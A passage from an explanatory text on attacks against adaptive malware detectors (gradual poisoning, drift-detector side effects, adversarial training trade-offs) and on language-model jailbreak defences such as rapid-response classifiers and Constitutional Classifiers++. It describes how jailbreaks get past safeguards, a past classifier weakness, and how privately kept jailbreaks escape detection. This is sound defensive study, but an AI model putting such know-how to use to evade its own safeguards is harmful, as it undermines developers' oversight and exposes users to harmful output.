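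This reliably picked out the dictionary messages, since each of them makes the filter worse at classifying ordinary mail. It didn't work against an attack meant to block one particular future message, because nothing in the trusted set resembled that message. An attacker can also spread the damage over time. If a defender rejects only monthly updates that lower accuracy on the trusted set by more than one point, updates that each lower it by half a point will all pass, and accuracy will fall six points in a year. The defender can catch this by comparing each new detector with the one from a year ago as well as with last month's. The trusted set also needs updating, or it will eventually favour detectors that are good at recognising old mail.

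Adding more poisoned files doesn't always help the attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot simulated an attacker who adds altered but harmless files with correct labels, so checking the labels doesn't expose the attack. Against the drift detector CADE, the attack was sometimes less successful when there were more of these files. CADE has to keep enough information to reconstruct each file, and as the altered files became more numerous, it placed them in a separate area from normal software. Malware with the same alteration then looked unusual. This is a side effect of how CADE works, so other drift detectors may not share it.

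### Is an updated detector easier to attack?

A detector that has just adapted to new malware can still be easy to fool. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a version of the adaptive method that Li and Bertino had helped develop. They updated it every month with 500 labels on Windows malware from 2024. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families hadn't appeared the month before.

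An attacker with full access to the model, who could slightly alter every number in its input, succeeded every time. A more realistic attacker, who could see only the detector's scores and had to produce working programs, succeeded 13% of the time. Li, Akil and Bertino then added training against each attack to the monthly update.

| Training added to the update | Success with full access | Success with scores only | Time per update |
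|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 0.24 hours |
| Against the full-access attack | as low as 3.2% | no consistent improvement | about 0.7 to 1.1 hours |
| Against the scores-only attack, new malware | 100% | 5.1% | 0.76 hours |
| Against the scores-only attack, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 18.4 hours |

Training against one attack gave no reliable protection against the other, which agrees with what Kaufmann and colleagues found for images. Even the attack used in training became much more successful when the attacker could make changes four times as large as those in training. The approach in the last row is a poor choice for the defender because it lowered the detection rate for ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points. Training only on altered versions of the new malware lowered that rate by at most four points and took less than an hour a month, so it seems sensible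 for a defender who expects attackers to see only scores.

The success rates count only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack, which keeps the comparison fair but sometimes leaves few samples. In September, 54 samples remained at the strictest false-alarm setting. The legitimate programs had no dates, so the experiment also leaves out how legitimate software changes over time.

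### Rapid response for language models

Developers of language models have the same problem with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes reacting quickly to new jailbreaks instead of trying to block them all in advance. When a developer observes a new jailbreak, they use a language model to generate many similar examples, then use those examples to update a safeguard.

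In one study, the best method was to train a classifier that screens inputs. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, it cut the success rate of those strategies by a factor of more than 240. For a set of jailbreaks that differed from those examples, the factor was more than 15. If an attack had worked 30% of the time, these factors would reduce its success rate to about 0.1% and 2%, respectively.

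This is far fewer labels than the malware detectors needed, probably because the language model that writes the extra examples can already vary requests in many ways. But the attackers in the test didn't redesign their methods after the update. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the figures could have been much worse if they had.

Sometimes new examples aren't enough, and the developer has to change what the safeguard examines. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an earlier safeguard that judged the model's answers separately from the conversation, which left a weakness that attackers could exploit. The new version judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing power, a simpler classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. Anthropic reports that its system refused 0.05% of requests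 in ordinary use and performed well in over 1,700 hours of testing by people who tried to break it. The test results cover only the attacks that those people tried.

Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the first example of a new attack. This is easy when people share jailbreaks publicly, but if someone keeps a working method private and rarely uses it, the developer may never get an example to learn from.
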